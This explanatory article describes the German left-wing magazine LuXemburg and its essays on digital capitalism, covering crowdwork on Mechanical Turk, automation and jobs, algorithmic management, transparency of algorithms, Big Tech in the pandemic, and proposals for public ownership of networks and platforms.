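# LuXemburg magazine on digital capitalism and digital socialism

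## What is LuXemburg, and when has it written about digital technology?

LuXemburg is a German-language political magazine that the Rosa Luxemburg Foundation in Berlin has published since 2009. Its subtitle, *Gesellschaftsanalyse und linke Praxis*, means "social analysis and left practice". Academics, trade unionists, politicians and activists write for it, mostly for readers who are already on the left. Digital technology is a side subject for the magazine, but the editors devoted a whole issue to it at the end of 2015 and another to economic planning in May 2024. Both issues are part of a wider debate about digital capitalism and what might replace it.

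*Digital capitalism* is an economy in which firms profit from owning data, software, networks and online marketplaces. Much of that business runs through *platforms*, online services that connect users, sellers or workers and set the terms on which they deal, as Amazon does for the shops that sell through its site. *Socialisation*, in German *Vergesellschaftung*, is the move of firms or resources from private ownership into democratic common control. It has a legal basis in Article 15 of the German constitution, which allows a law to transfer land, natural resources and means of production into common ownership in return for compensation. *Democratic planning* means deciding collectively what an economy produces, instead of leaving this to profit or central command. In LuXemburg's 2024 issue *Zukunft mit Plan* ("A Future with a Plan"), Sabine Nuss complained that anyone who talks of planning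 must first explain that they do not mean the command economy of East Germany.

"Digital socialism" is a convenient label for proposals to put digital networks under common ownership and use computers to plan production. It is not a slogan of the magazine, and the phrase does not appear in the contents pages of issues 3/2015, 3/2019, 1/2024 or 1/2025. Julia Schramm did use it, with a question mark, in the title of an essay in *Digitale Revolution und Gesellschaft* (2019), a volume from the Rosa-Luxemburg-Stiftung's branch in Saxony.

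### The magazine and its publisher

The foundation is named after the socialist theorist Rosa Luxemburg, whom right-wing soldiers murdered in Berlin in 1919. It was founded in 1990 and is one of Germany's party foundations, which are political education organisations that are close to a party but legally separate from it, and are funded largely by public money. Its party is Die Linke (The Left), which is to the left of the Social Democrats. In LuXemburg's tenth-anniversary issue, *Socialism for Future* (2019), the magazine's editors called Die Linke "the party close to us" and recalled that the first editorial group had brought together party activists, researchers from the foundation and people from social movements.

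Federal ministries are credited with supporting other publications by the Rosa-Luxemburg-Stiftung, though these credits don't concern the magazine's budget. The education and research ministry paid for *Work in Progress. Work on Progress* (2021), a yearbook by doctoral students, and the Foreign Office supported *Rosa Remix* (2017), a book from the foundation's New York office.

LuXemburg succeeded an older journal, *Utopie kreativ*, and its first issue, "In der Krise" ("In the Crisis"), came out in the summer of 2009, during the financial crash. The founders thought the left had the right answers to the crash but was too splintered to act on them, so they wanted a magazine for strategic debate across its camps. Early issues cost ten euros and had a print run of 1,500. At the start of 2014 the editors made the magazine free, under a Creative Commons licence, and subscriptions doubled within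 three months. By 2019 they were printing 9,000 copies of each issue and sending another 3,300 electronically, to readers in 35 countries.

The magazine's website lists three issues a year, which seems out of date. A library catalogue entry that names Rosa-Luxemburg-Stiftung (2009) as the issuing body gives four issues a year until 2013, three from 2014 to 2022 and two since 2023. The back list in LuXemburg's *Gegen die Zerstörung der Zukunft* (2025) ("Against the Destruction of the Future") agrees with the catalogue, with two issues each for 2023 and 2024.

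The editors of LuXemburg call it the discussion organ of a plural left in search of a socialist transformation. That is the best reason to read an article in it as its author's view and not as a position of the foundation. The foundation's board is the legal publisher, and the imprints of 2015 and 2024 lack the usual sentence that signed articles express only the opinions of those who wrote them. The articles themselves settle the matter, because they contradict one another. The 2024 issue opens with a conversation among three people who agree that the climate crisis requires a planned cut in the use of energy and resources, and who then part ways:

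- Ulrike Herrmann, a business journalist, wants factories to stay in private hands while the state sets targets and rations scarce goods, as Britain did in the Second World War. She says outright that she is no ecosocialist.
- Raul Zelik, a political scientist, thinks it naive to expect the owners of BMW to agree to shrink their own power, and wants politics to curb it.
- Nuss doubts that the state is the right address for such demands at all. She would rather speak of a "cooperative economy".

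No foundation could hold all three positions at once.

LuXemburg does publish a range of opinions, but much of it comes from people who know each other and often work for the same institutions. Moritz Altenried, Malte Daniljuk and Markus Euskirchen were on the editorial team for the 2015 issue and also wrote for it. Bernd Riexinger was co-chair of Die Linke when he contributed an essay to the same issue, and Halina Wawzyniak was one of the party's members of parliament. Alex Demirović, who wrote for the 2019 and 2024 issues, is a founding member of the magazine and in 2019 chaired the foundation's scientific advisory board. More than 700 readers answered a survey that year, and 57 per cent of them wanted more controversy over important questions on the left. One asked the editors to give space now and then to people from outside their own political circle, and another had the impression that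 the magazine served a "theoretical bubble".

### Issues and texts on digital technology

In a 2019 retrospective, the editors counted 35 issues, 600 authors and hundreds of online texts. They listed the decade's main themes as protest movements, ecology, feminism, trade unions, migration, class politics and the role of left parties. Digital technology was not on the list, though they did mention strikes at Amazon. The magazine published one large cluster of texts on digital technology, followed by individual pieces.

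The cluster of writing on digital technology is LuXemburg's issue 3/2015, *Smarte neue Welt* ("Smart New World"). It came out in mid-December 2015 at the earliest, since its events page covers a lecture already held on 14 December. The editors grouped the printed issue's fifteen essays and interviews on digital technology under the names of three computer keys, and published six more online.

"Shift" contains the texts on changes in work and power. Evgeny Morozov, a critic of Silicon Valley, warns in an interview against believing the hype. Ralf Krämer asks whether robots will take jobs, and Tanja Carstensen asks why digital work has barely changed relations between men and women. Altenried asks why supposedly intelligent machines still need people to work in them. Rainer Fischbach writes about smart objects, and Daniljuk writes about high technology as an instrument of global dominance.

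The texts under "ctrl" deal with everyday life. Stefan Selke criticises lifelogging, the constant recording of one's own body and habits. Nina Scholz traces the links between hippies and the founders of internet companies, Dagmar Fink returns to the feminist theorist Donna Haraway, and Vassilis Tsianos describes how refugees use smartphones to cross borders.

"Esc" covers ways out, with an interview with the legal scholar Frank Pasquale on algorithms and transparency, and pieces by Euskirchen on political hacking, Christoph Spehr on labour policy, and Riexinger on "infrastructure socialism", a programme of public, democratically run basic services. Wawzyniak criticises her own party for its digital backwardness. Among the online texts, Klaus Pickshaus examines how the metalworkers' union IG Metall has dealt with "Industrie 4.0", the German catchphrase for the networked factory, and Francesca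 Bria writes about the smart city.

After that, LuXemburg wrote about digital technology less often. The anniversary issue, 3/2019, has one essay with digital technology in its title, "Die Steuerungswende. Wirtschaftsplanung im digitalen Zeitalter" ("The Turn in Steering. Economic Planning in the Digital Age"), by Simon Schaupp and Georg Jochum. An English special edition, Rosa-Luxemburg-Stiftung's *Socialism for Future*, followed in May 2020. When advertising it, the foundation mentioned ecological destruction, military conflict, the radical right and the Green New Deal, but not digital technology.

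In April 2021 the magazine's website published *Big Tech und die Pandemie*, an essay on the large technology companies in the Covid-19 pandemic. In its subtitle, Maschewski and Nosthoff (2021) asked whether these firms were "smart saviours" in an emergency. Issue 1/2024, published in May 2024, contains eighteen printed texts and five online texts. Only one of them, an online text by Tobias Gralke, names digital technology in its title, "Wer regiert die digitale Stadt in der Klimakrise?" ("Who Governs the Digital City in the Climate Crisis?"). Issue 1/2025 also lists a single text on the subject, again online, "Der kommende Technofeudalismus" ("The Coming Technofeudalism") by the French economist Cédric Durand. The editors announced in that issue that they now regard printed and online texts as equals.

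Altenried's 2015 essay is the only one in this sequence to name artificial intelligence in its title, which plays on the human labour behind the machine. Titles are only a rough guide, though, since an essay on planning may well discuss computers without mentioning them there. The 2015 contributors were writing seven years before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. The technology they faced was networked factories, fitness apps, smartphones and online piecework.

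Durand's essay, from 2025, is the latest text on digital technology in the sequence. The sequence ends with issue 1/2025, but LuXemburg kept publishing online. One article from 2025 discusses the state election due in Saxony-Anhalt the following year, and another deals with the US government's attack on universities. It is unclear what, if anything, the magazine published on AI between then and the end of 2026.

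### The editorials of 2015 and 2024

The editors wrote in their one-page 2015 editorial that slogans such as "Industrie 4.0" and "second machine age" make it hard to tell structural change from ideology. They then asked the left two questions.

One was about who has the power of disposal over data, algorithms and communication networks. The German word, *Verfügungsgewalt*, means the power to decide what happens to a thing, which goes beyond legal ownership. A person may have a legal claim to the data on her phone and still have no say in what a company does with them. The editors observed that this power lies increasingly with private corporations, which also make the data and networks available for state surveillance and digital warfare. They added that a right to public networks was not yet a prominent left-wing project, although it could build on existing movements.

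The editors also asked to whom the time freed by automation belongs. If a new machine lets a workforce produce the same quantity in fewer hours, the result can be a shorter working week for everyone, unemployment for some of the staff, or extra profit for the owner, and the technology alone does not determine which. They then asked where the state's revenue will come from if the gains from automation go to private owners. This is a practical worry in Germany, where income tax and social insurance contributions depend heavily on wages.

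Further down the page, the editors of LuXemburg asked what opportunities the new technologies offer for society-wide planning and how the left could use them. None of the fifteen printed titles addresses these questions. Schaupp and Jochum's essay, four years later, is the first in the sequence to mention both planning and digital technology in its title.

In 2024 the editors took up economic planning as a response to the climate crisis. They conceded that most people associate a planned economy with the failure of an authoritarian, inefficient and out-of-touch Soviet-style socialism. But they argued that the capitalist market is now visibly failing too, because the pursuit of profit and growth at any price is driving the world towards disaster. Stopping climate change would take a radical change of course, which they said seems possible only against the interests of capital. In their view,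 a conversion on this scale appears feasible only if it is planned, and the plan should follow the interests of the majority. They called democracy the central problem: who decides what gets produced, whose needs count, and how a planned economy can avoid both authoritarian rigidity and endless, exhausting negotiation. They offered "many good ideas" rather than a master plan.

That argument does not depend on computers, and the editorial does not mention data, algorithms or networks. In 2015 the magazine had instead started from technology and treated planning as one of its possible uses. Ecology got only half a sentence and some captions to photographs of Google's data centres. The captions put the consumption of data centres in Germany at 10 to 15 terawatt hours and compared the internet's worldwide demand with the output of thirty nuclear power stations. The magazine's ecological case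 for planning is also older than its technological one. The cover of issue 3/2012, "Grüner Sozialismus" ("Green Socialism"), already listed "social planning" next to ecosocialism.

The 2024 issue does discuss digital firms as examples of economic planning. In the opening conversation, Zelik cites Amazon's coordination of production and supply chains as evidence that capitalist companies now plan more comprehensively than any socialist state ever did. In a motto at the front of the issue, the writers Leigh Phillips and Michal Rozworski similarly say that the planned economy is already all around us, only in hierarchical and undemocratic form. Zelik concludes that existing planning needs to become democratic. Nuss objects that this makes democratic planning sound like more of what companies already do, when the purpose of planning and the relations between the people involved would have to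 change.

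## What do its authors say digital technology does to work?

In 2015 the editors of LuXemburg asked who owns the time that machines save. Four essays in the same issue look at what happens to work. None of the writers predicts that paid work will disappear. They worry more about who does it, on what terms, and who keeps the savings.

### Will robots take the jobs?

Ralf Krämer, who works on economic policy for the German service union ver.di, wrote his LuXemburg essay when newspapers were reporting that robots threatened 59 per cent of German jobs, or 18 million. The reports were based on a study by Carsten Brzeski and Inga Burk, who applied to Germany a method that Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne devised in Oxford in 2013 to estimate how likely computers were to take over each occupation.

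Krämer objects that such a probability has no date attached and is not a count of lost jobs. He also finds some of the probabilities hard to believe. Brzeski and Burk gave 98 per cent for bookkeeping, 93 per cent for warehouse, postal and delivery work, and 92 per cent for shop assistants. They rated general descriptions of occupations, but a real job is connected to other people's jobs, which makes it harder to remove. New machines also cost money, and firms need time to rebuild their operations around them. In a report for the German labour ministry, the Centre for European Economic Research looked at the tasks people actually do at work and arrived at much lower probabilities. It thought the overall effect on employment could even be positive.

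Krämer's argument rests mainly on arithmetic. A country's output equals output per hour, times hours per worker, times the number of workers. The total amount of work therefore shrinks only if output per hour grows faster than output. If half of all jobs vanished within twenty years, the remaining half would have to produce as much as everyone does now. Output per hour would have to double, which takes growth of 3.5 per cent a year. German productivity grew faster than that in the 1970s, at almost 4 per cent a year, but between 2000 and 2015 it grew by only about 1 per cent a year, despite the internet.

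Krämer blames the slowdown partly on weak investment and the spread of low-wage work, but mainly on structural change. When an industry's productivity grows faster than demand for its goods, its share of employment falls, and its further gains add less to the national average. A sector with half the workforce and productivity growth of 4 per cent a year adds about two percentage points to national productivity growth, but only one once it has shrunk to a quarter of the workforce. Industry's share of German employment fell from about half in the 1950s to a quarter, while services rose from about a third to almost three quarters. Krämer expects digital technology to repeat this process within services, so that the work that is hardest to automate, such as care, takes up a growing share. He therefore accepts the usual projection of about 1.5 per cent a year.

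Even at that rate, the same output would need about a quarter less labour after twenty years. Employment would stay level only if output grew by about a third or working hours fell. Krämer thinks capitalism can produce this growth, as competition pushes prices down, real incomes rise, and firms bring out new products. But he doesn't trust this to happen by itself. If companies and the rich keep the gains and put them into financial assets or investments abroad, demand at home will stall, and mass unemployment becomes a real danger. He wants unions and the left to make sure real wages rise and hours fall at least in step with productivity.

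His reliance on growth is hard to reconcile with the magazine's 2024 issue, in which everyone in the opening conversation wanted a planned cut in energy and resource use. Shorter hours fit that aim much better than raising output by a third.

Halina Wawzyniak, also writing in the 2015 issue, was less calm than Krämer. She assumed that robots and sensors would reduce the amount of paid work, and complained that her own party, Die Linke, had barely thought about the consequences. She favoured an unconditional basic income, minimum pay for freelancers and tax-funded social insurance. She also wanted to reopen the debate about a levy on the value that companies create, since a levy on wages brings in less when machines replace staff. She gave no estimate of how much work would disappear, so her proposals are best read as precautions in case Krämer was wrong.

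So far Krämer looks right about jobs and too optimistic about productivity. Germany had about 43 million people in work in 2015 and about 46 million in 2024, while output per hour grew by less than 1 per cent a year. But those figures mostly cover the years before capable AI agents, which are programs that carry out long tasks on their own. As of late 2026, agents often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. Yet US productivity has recently grown by only about 2 per cent a year, which is above Krämer's 1.5 per cent but far below the 3.5 per cent he associated with losing half of all jobs. His prediction of strong growth in software development jobs now looks the least secure, because his argument depends on there being a lot of work that machines cannot do, and offices have much less of it than in 2015.

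### The people inside the machine

Moritz Altenried's essay in LuXemburg is about *crowdwork*, a kind of work that computers have created. Small tasks are given out online to many people, who are usually paid by the piece. His main example is Amazon's platform Mechanical Turk.

A company, which the platform calls a requester, posts tasks such as labelling pictures, finding mistakes in short texts or filling in a survey. The German energy company EnBW had the crowd type up its customers' handwritten meter readings, because computers often have trouble with handwriting. A worker logs in at home, accepts a task and sends back the result. The requester alone decides whether the work is good enough and whether to pay. A requester who refuses to pay still keeps all rights to the work, which Altenried says practically invites wage theft. The workers have no employment contract, only the platform's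 terms and conditions, and they need good ratings to get more tasks.

In 2015, checking whether a picture was suitable for children paid two to five cents, and a ten-minute survey paid about 50 cents. Someone who always found the next survey immediately would earn about three dollars an hour. Most workers made between one and three dollars an hour, and only very experienced ones got near the minimum wage.

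Altenried quotes Christina, a 29-year-old from Missouri who looks after five children while her husband works full-time away from home. She does tasks for eight to ten hours a day, whenever the housework and the children leave her time, and on some days earns just ten dollars. She puts the money towards medical costs and electricity bills. Like many of the women he quotes, she is glad to have the work, since she could hardly take a job outside the house.

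Her situation explains why Altenried compares crowdwork to the piecework and home-based work of early capitalism, when women sewed at home for a few pennies per garment. Working at home let a woman earn money alongside unpaid care, and it let the buyer pretend she was only filling her idle hours and didn't need a proper wage. Piece rates pushed her to work fast without a foreman in the room. Marx called them a most fertile source of wage deductions and capitalist cheating. On Mechanical Turk the buyer doesn't pay for rejected work or for the time a worker spends looking for tasks.

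Amazon named its Mechanical Turk platform after an eighteenth-century chess-playing automaton, which was dressed as a Turk and had a human player hidden inside. It advertised the service as "artificial artificial intelligence". Altenried takes this literally, arguing that the platform disguises human labour and sells it as computing. He calls the result digital Taylorism, after Frederick Taylor, the American engineer who split factory work into small, standardised, timed steps. The parallel fits the tasks well but the workplace less well, because Taylor's workers shared a factory, while crowdworkers may be on different continents and compete with each other on pay.

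Altenried's figures on scale are estimates. He gives 500,000 registered workers on Mechanical Turk, perhaps 10,000 to 40,000 of them active at any moment, and cites the union IG Metall for a million crowdworkers in Germany. Registering is free, so these figures don't measure how many people live off such work. He quotes letters that workers wrote for a campaign addressed to Amazon's head, Jeff Bezos. The letters are good evidence of how the work feels to people with a grievance, but they aren't a representative sample. He does include Carolyn, a 68-year-old pensioner with a doctorate who does the tasks mainly to keep her mind fresh.

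He also noticed that crowdworkers were helping to make themselves redundant. Image-recognition software learns from thousands of labelled pictures, and labelling them is ideal crowdwork. A decade later, Knütter (2025) wrote in *Nicht intelligent, aber schnell*, an article for the left-wing daily *junge Welt*, that millions of people in countries with hardly any labour protection supply AI systems with information and train them for starvation wages. This fits Altenried's account much better than the idea that better machines would end this kind of work.

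Crowdworkers have some ways to fight back. The computer scientists Lilly Irani and Six Silberman built Turkopticon, a website and browser add-on that lets workers rate requesters and warn each other about bad payers. If enough experienced workers avoid a company, its tasks take longer to finish, which Altenried regards as an early form of digital strike. IG Metall later set up a similar site for rating platforms. Altenried doesn't expect such tools to change much unless crowdworkers also organise politically with other people in insecure jobs.

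### Why has digital work barely changed relations between men and women?

Christina's day of tasks squeezed between chores resembles what the sociologist Tanja Carstensen describes in her LuXemburg essay. The essay opens with an invented couple, Anna and Paul, on the sofa after the children have gone to bed. Anna comforts a friend on Facebook, finishes an email to a client she began at the playground, and looks for a small paid writing job on a crowdwork site. Paul reads the compliments on his post in his company's internal network and goes back to editing a Wikipedia article.

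Both of them work and have the same technology. Carstensen argues that the devices make it easier for Anna to do everything and give nobody a reason to ask why she has to. Before smartphones, an hour at the playground was lost to her employer, but now she can answer emails there. The technology helps women cope with a double load without shifting any of it to men. Carstensen sees some gains. Someone with a sick child can work from home and stay visible to colleagues through the firm's online network, and women in isolated situations find support on social media. But workloads and time pressure have also grown, and they tend to use up the freedom that flexible hours were supposed to bring.

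Crowdwork puts women's pensions at further risk. Interrupted careers, part-time jobs and low pay already reduce many women's German state pensions, and badly paid tasks without social insurance widen the gap. Carstensen also finds that unpaid work online can reverse the usual roles, with men doing a great deal of it in technical projects such as open-source software. Researchers had hardly considered what this means for relations between the sexes.

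Her evidence is limited to interviews and earlier research, with no figures on how couples divided housework before and after they went online. So she claims only that there were few signs of a change in the division of labour, though the potential existed. She concludes that new technology can be an occasion for raising old feminist demands about pay and care, but that it won't settle them.

### Software as a manager

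*Algorithmic management* is the use of software to assign, monitor, rate or pay work in place of a human manager. The four essays describe parts of this without using the term. Mechanical Turk breaks up the work and passes it on automatically, and workers' ratings affect which tasks they can get. But workers still choose their tasks and the requester approves the payment, so the software replaces only some of what a manager does.

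Other contributors discussed related ideas. The legal scholar Frank Pasquale mentioned performance-management software in his interview on opaque algorithms. In a 2015 LuXemburg essay on self-tracking, Stefan Selke described firms that combine data on each employee into a single health score for the workforce. The score affects what the company health insurer charges, so colleagues with unhealthy habits come under pressure without a manager having to say anything to them.

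In Germany, riders for the food delivery company Lieferando get their instructions by phone, and an algorithm sets their shifts, deliveries and even their bonuses, according to Helming's *Yet to be delivered*, a text for the research and campaign group AlgorithmWatch. Only the company knows how these decisions come about. Unlike Altenried's crowdworkers, who knew that a requester had rejected their work, a rider who gets fewer shifts can't tell whether she was too slow, turned down too many orders or was simply unlucky, which makes it hard to complain.

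Companies use the same methods in warehouses, on people with ordinary employment contracts. In *Amazonismus*, a study of Amazon's logistics centres, Barthel describes how managers combine a relaxed company culture with digital technology that simplifies the work, monitors staff and keeps them under constant pressure to perform. The 2015 essays on work concentrated on freelancers at home and on the networked factory, and largely overlooked warehouse employees.

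It is hard to say how many people have such a manager. Fairwork (2021), a research project that rates working conditions on platforms, cited estimates that almost 6 per cent of workers in Germany got at least a quarter of their income from platform work. Those estimates leave out warehouses and offices. The DGB's *einblick Sonderausgabe Künstliche Intelligenz* (2026), a publication of the German trade union confederation, reports that two thirds of employees use AI tools. Most of this use probably doesn't involve being managed by software. The same publication reports that the most common use of ChatGPT at work is writing, mainly revising existing texts.

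After 2015, LuXemburg's texts on digital technology turned more to planning and corporate power than to the workplace. The Rosa Luxemburg Foundation continued to follow Amazon, publishing a study in which Boewe and Schulten interviewed trade unionists and experts on the company and traced how strikes there became more international and more political. Both also wrote for LuXemburg in 2025.

### Is the future of work still open?

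Christoph Spehr, a politician and author who was spokesman of Die Linke's Bremen branch until November 2015, argues in LuXemburg that digital technology doesn't dictate how people will work, since the same technology can serve different business plans. German companies and the German government want a fully automated factory that goes on making cars. American firms such as Google would rather sell mobility, so that customers buy access to various kinds of transport and carmakers merely supply the hardware. Chinese researchers coined the term "cloud manufacturing" for a model in which a firm with hardly any plant of its own rents capacity in many factories, much as one rents space on a server.

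Spehr criticises the German labour ministry for asking only how employees can endure the change. He sees a widening split between crowdworkers, who he says earn about $1.25 an hour, and a small elite of programmers with free meals and time for their own projects. Scarce skills alone do not guarantee workers a fair deal, and even the elite has had to fight its employers. Between 2005 and 2009, Google, Apple, Intel and other firms had an agreement not to poach each other's staff, and they later paid $415 million to settle a lawsuit by employees.

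His proposals go well beyond better protection:

- **Rights at work:** Everyone should get a fifth of their working time for projects of their own, as Google once allowed, and a right to move up into more skilled work. Anyone who has already worked for a firm, including as a crowdworker or agency worker, should have priority when it fills a post.
- **A say in the firm:** Employees should have full information and a vote on all important decisions, which headquarters and investors could not override.
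- **Public influence:** The state should hold compulsory stakes in companies, and owners, employees and representatives of society should share control in equal thirds.
- **Education:** The state should relieve families of private education costs. Companies that want more mathematicians and engineers should train them at their own expense.
- **A right to good work:** The law should guarantee freedom of speech, room for decisions and chances of promotion at work. It should also hand over platforms for insecure work to the people who work on them.

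Spehr says this would not yet be socialism. It would still be a huge change in German company law, and he doesn't estimate the costs or explain how to win a majority for it. A German law could perhaps transfer clickworker, the largest German platform in 2015, to its workers, but not Mechanical Turk. The worker-owned platform would then have to compete with an American one that pays a dollar or two an hour. Spehr's proposal would need either international rules or customers willing to pay more.

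His basic point has held up better than the details. The DGB (2026) likewise rejects the idea that the use of AI is a natural process, and wants to shape it so that it leads to good work rather than new insecurity or control. Barthel (2023), in *Amazonismus. Management im digitalen Kapitalismus*, also leaves open which way of organising work will win, and treats Amazon's model as one contested possibility. But Amazon already uses that model in its warehouses, while most of Spehr's proposals still need a law.

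## Who should own data, platforms and networks, according to its authors?

Spehr wanted the law to hand platforms for insecure work to the people who work on them. Other contributors to the 2015 issue addressed the editors' wider question of who should have power over data, algorithms and networks. Some would keep the companies privately owned but require them to explain what their software does. Others want public ownership but rarely agree on how much of the digital economy it should cover.

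### Why do we need the left if we have Google?

The editors of LuXemburg printed this question from Evgeny Morozov in large type at the front of the issue. He doesn't address it in those words in his interview, but his criticism of Silicon Valley contains an answer.

Morozov begins with *solutionism*, his word for the habit of looking at problems mainly in terms of whether they have a quick, usually technical fix. For example, once people can record and store everything, solutionists start to treat forgetting as a defect. Similarly, once an app can compare what someone says today with what she said two years ago, a change of mind begins to look like an error. Morozov thinks that forgetting, excuses and even hypocrisy enrich human life, and that fixing them wastes effort needed for more urgent questions.

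Obesity is a real problem, but Morozov objects to the devices and apps that technology firms offer so that people can monitor themselves. He accepts that such an app can help its user, but complains that it turns a dispute about an industry into a matter of personal discipline. Nobody then has to limit the power of McDonald's and other food companies, which probably have much more to do with the causes.

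The IT expert Rainer Fischbach describes a similar case in the same issue. The smart meter, a networked electricity meter, was supposed to help Germany switch to renewable energy by running washing machines and dishwashers when wind and sun supply enough power. He estimates that household electricity accounts for about 3 per cent of the country's primary energy use and that the meter can shift perhaps a tenth of it, or 0.3 per cent of the total. The meter also uses electricity itself. Electric cars and heat pumps have since given households more consumption to shift, so the figure is dated, but in 2015 it was a fair way to test the large benefits promised for the meter.

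Morozov recalls that twenty years earlier, critics expected neoliberal governments to make everyone pay for their own health care and education. Now Silicon Valley willingly covers part of the cost in exchange for data, so Google can look like a cheap replacement for the welfare state. But he argues, as in the obesity example, that a free app will not regulate the food industry or reverse a privatisation, and that people who want those things still need a political movement.

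He also warns the left against treating "the internet" as a force of nature to which politics must adapt. Several large internet companies had paid for an American campaign whose slogan was that the internet was unstoppable. He observes that what is supposedly best for the internet is often best for Silicon Valley.

Morozov can easily imagine a version of the taxi platform Uber without driver ratings and insecure jobs. He says this would require public control of mobile operating systems, apps, platforms and sources of finance, as well as declaring data a common good. A city that owned all its residents' travel data, for example, would still depend on Apple and Google for the phones on which they book their rides.

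Morozov had come to this position recently. e-flux's *Facebook turned Evgeny Morozov into a Marxist (sort of)* quotes a *New Left Review* interview in which he says he used to see himself in the "pragmatic centre", as more or less a social democrat. The scale of data collection by Google and Facebook convinced him that regulation could not control them. Museo Reina Sofía's reading list *El capitalismo digital y sus descontentos* (2018) includes the 2015 interview under a Spanish title meaning "Socialise the Data Centres".

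### What can transparency achieve?

Frank Pasquale has more faith in regulation. In his LuXemburg interview, he defines an algorithm as a step-by-step procedure for turning an input into an output, such as a recipe. He worries about algorithms that companies and authorities keep secret, which he calls black boxes. For example, a bank's software turns a customer's data into a credit score, and the customer cannot find out how.

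Pasquale would keep such software, because fixed rules can restrain an official who is plainly biased. But outsiders must be able to check both the data and the code, or one set of biases may replace another. He says this is almost impossible in many fields, from finance to policing. With search engines, outsiders cannot even see all the results. Google personalises its results and keeps the extent of this secret, so people who report that their name comes first know only that it does in the results Google shows them.

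Pasquale's main proposal is a duty to keep tamper-proof logs of all the data that enter a system. An inspector could then find out whether a credit score draws on health data, which Pasquale thinks it never should, even if the calculation is too complicated for anyone to follow. In some fields he would also require an explanation that an ordinary person can understand. American law already requires credit assessors to give reasons for their decisions, although the industry resisted this. Where no one can explain a calculation, he would limit the decisions it may be used for. A bank that cannot give customers a full account of how it handled their loan applications could lose its state benefits. He also wants the people who choose to use an algorithm to be liable for negligence and discrimination.

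The European Union later adopted part of this idea in its AI Act of 2024, which requires the makers of high-risk systems to build in automatic logging. The idea suits a credit score, which uses a limited number of facts about one person. It is harder to apply to a large language model, because a list of everything in its training data would be too long for anyone to read.

Pasquale's reforms would leave the companies with their owners. Suppose someone finds from a log that a bank marks down applicants from a poor district. The applicants can complain and a regulator can forbid the practice, but the bank still owns the data, decides what profit it wants from each loan and chooses what to build next with what it knows. The regulator also needs staff, and Pasquale says the American system for recording securities trades, which he considers a good model, is terribly short of money.

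A socialised platform would still need his logs and the same inspections as a private one. Police forces already belong to the state, and he finds their software as hard to check as a bank's.

### How did technology firms enter health care?

In a 2021 essay, Felix Maschewski and Anna-Verena Nosthoff argue that Google, Apple, Facebook and Amazon used the Covid-19 pandemic to build services on which patients, employers and governments came to depend. They call this infrastructural power, and inspectors could do little about it. The attraction was partly commercial, as a 2020 forecast put the digital health market at 979 billion dollars worldwide by 2025, and almost 57 billion in Germany.

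Since 2018 Verily, a health subsidiary of Google's parent company, Alphabet, had been equipping 10,000 people with watches that tracked their steps and sleep over four years. The participants also took eye and genetic tests. In March 2020, while public authorities hesitated, Verily and Google set up a website to coordinate coronavirus testing in parts of the United States. Almost 1.7 million people had used it by February 2021. Verily then recruited some of them for research on immune reactions. It also sold employers a programme in which staff report their symptoms daily through an app. The companies had once needed partners to obtain patient records, often without the patients' knowledge, but could now collect health data themselves.

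Facebook helped two American universities reach users for a symptom survey that more than 50,000 people answered each day. Maschewski and Nosthoff note that the company did not receive the answers. It used location data from its own apps to map people's movements, but the authors found little proof that these maps helped. Facebook also offered health organisations and ministries free advertising space worth 120 million dollars, which the authors suspect was partly an attempt to repair its image after several data scandals.

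Amazon was the most openly commercial of the four. It started selling prescription drugs online in the United States in November 2020 and tested a remote medical service, Amazon Care, on its employees around Seattle. Its Halo wristband estimated body fat from photographs that users took of themselves half-naked and uploaded to Amazon's servers. It could also analyze the wearer's voice and classify her tone as happy or irritated.

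These cases are better evidence of the companies' ambition than of their success. Amazon closed Amazon Care at the end of 2022 and discontinued the Halo in 2023, though it also bought a chain of doctors' practices in the US that year.

Contact tracing is the best evidence for infrastructural power. In April 2020 Apple and Google announced a common interface that let phones exchange anonymous codes by Bluetooth, and almost all national tracing apps in Europe came to use it. The German government first favoured matching contacts on a central server, but dropped that plan within weeks because privacy experts objected and Apple would not change its system to allow it. Two companies therefore narrowed an elected government's choices, as Maschewski and Nosthoff fear. But the companies' system also gave the state less information than a central server would have, which complicates the case for public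 control.

### What would be public, who would run it and who would pay?

In LuXemburg, Bernd Riexinger argues for "infrastructure socialism", including an investment programme for education, health, care, transport, energy and housing. He says that markets and competition have no place in most of these services, which should meet people's needs and be free to use. He expects the programme to create more than a million jobs with collective agreements.

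He adds a fund for a "solidarity economy". It would support cooperatives in fields such as urban ecology and health care, as well as *digital commons* (shared resources that nobody owns privately) in education and culture. The fund would be an alternative to the government's digital agenda, which he regards as billions in subsidies for private corporations.

Riexinger argues that private IT, telecommunications and research infrastructure must pass into public ownership if society is to decide democratically on investment, knowledge and the use of technology. Under his plan, public companies and cooperatives would develop new technology, and employees would get enforceable rights over investment decisions and a veto on outsourcing. He also wants new forms of direct participation, because works councils could not handle all this alone. Firms that accept public subsidies could be required to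 give their staff shares in return.

Riexinger wants to fund this through higher taxes on companies and the wealthy, but gives no total cost. If each of the million jobs cost 50,000 euros a year, wages and contributions would come to 50 billion euros, about a sixth of the German federal budget in 2015. Some of this would return to the state as taxes. Building schools and compensating the owners of the networks would cost extra.

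He also does not specify which networks he means. German cables and phone masts would be the easiest to take over, because they are in the country and the state still owned almost a third of Deutsche Telekom at the time. A German law could not transfer Google's search engine or Apple's operating system.

Halina Wawzyniak wants access and rights more than a change of owner. Some regions still lacked fast internet in 2015, and poor municipalities struggled to pay their share of federal broadband schemes. She wants Die Linke to write its own broadband plan, including how to finance it. She prefers cables to mobile connections, which are expensive for users and often fail. She also wants the law to treat a computer as part of the minimum a person needs to live, so that bailiffs cannot seize it.

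Spehr's other main demand is *net neutrality*, the rule that providers forward all data as fast as they can, regardless of sender or content. Mobile companies were breaking this rule by charging certain services a fee to be exempt from customers' monthly data limits, which small competitors could not afford. Spehr wanted to extend the rule to industry, so that the operators of networked factories could not favour particular suppliers.

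Wawzyniak had some success with ideas like these without any nationalisation. In 2017 Germany largely abolished the rule that made people liable for copyright violations by others on their Wi-Fi, as she had demanded. In 2021 the European Court of Justice ruled against special mobile tariffs of the kind she described. Morozov's view that regulation cannot control the industry is too sweeping, at least for network operators, though neither change did much to reduce the power of Google or Apple.

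### Could cities make a start?

Francesca Bria's online text for the 2015 issue discusses the smart city, which her title places between neoliberal urban planning and infrastructure socialism. At the time, she and Morozov were working on a study of the subject for the Rosa-Luxemburg-Stiftung. In an announcement for a lecture by Morozov, the foundation describes the smart city as consulting firms like to present it, with intelligent traffic lights, networked rubbish bins and sensors that guarantee everyone's safety. The foundation also published a paper by Pasquale and Jathan Sadowski on the dangers of surveillance in such cities.

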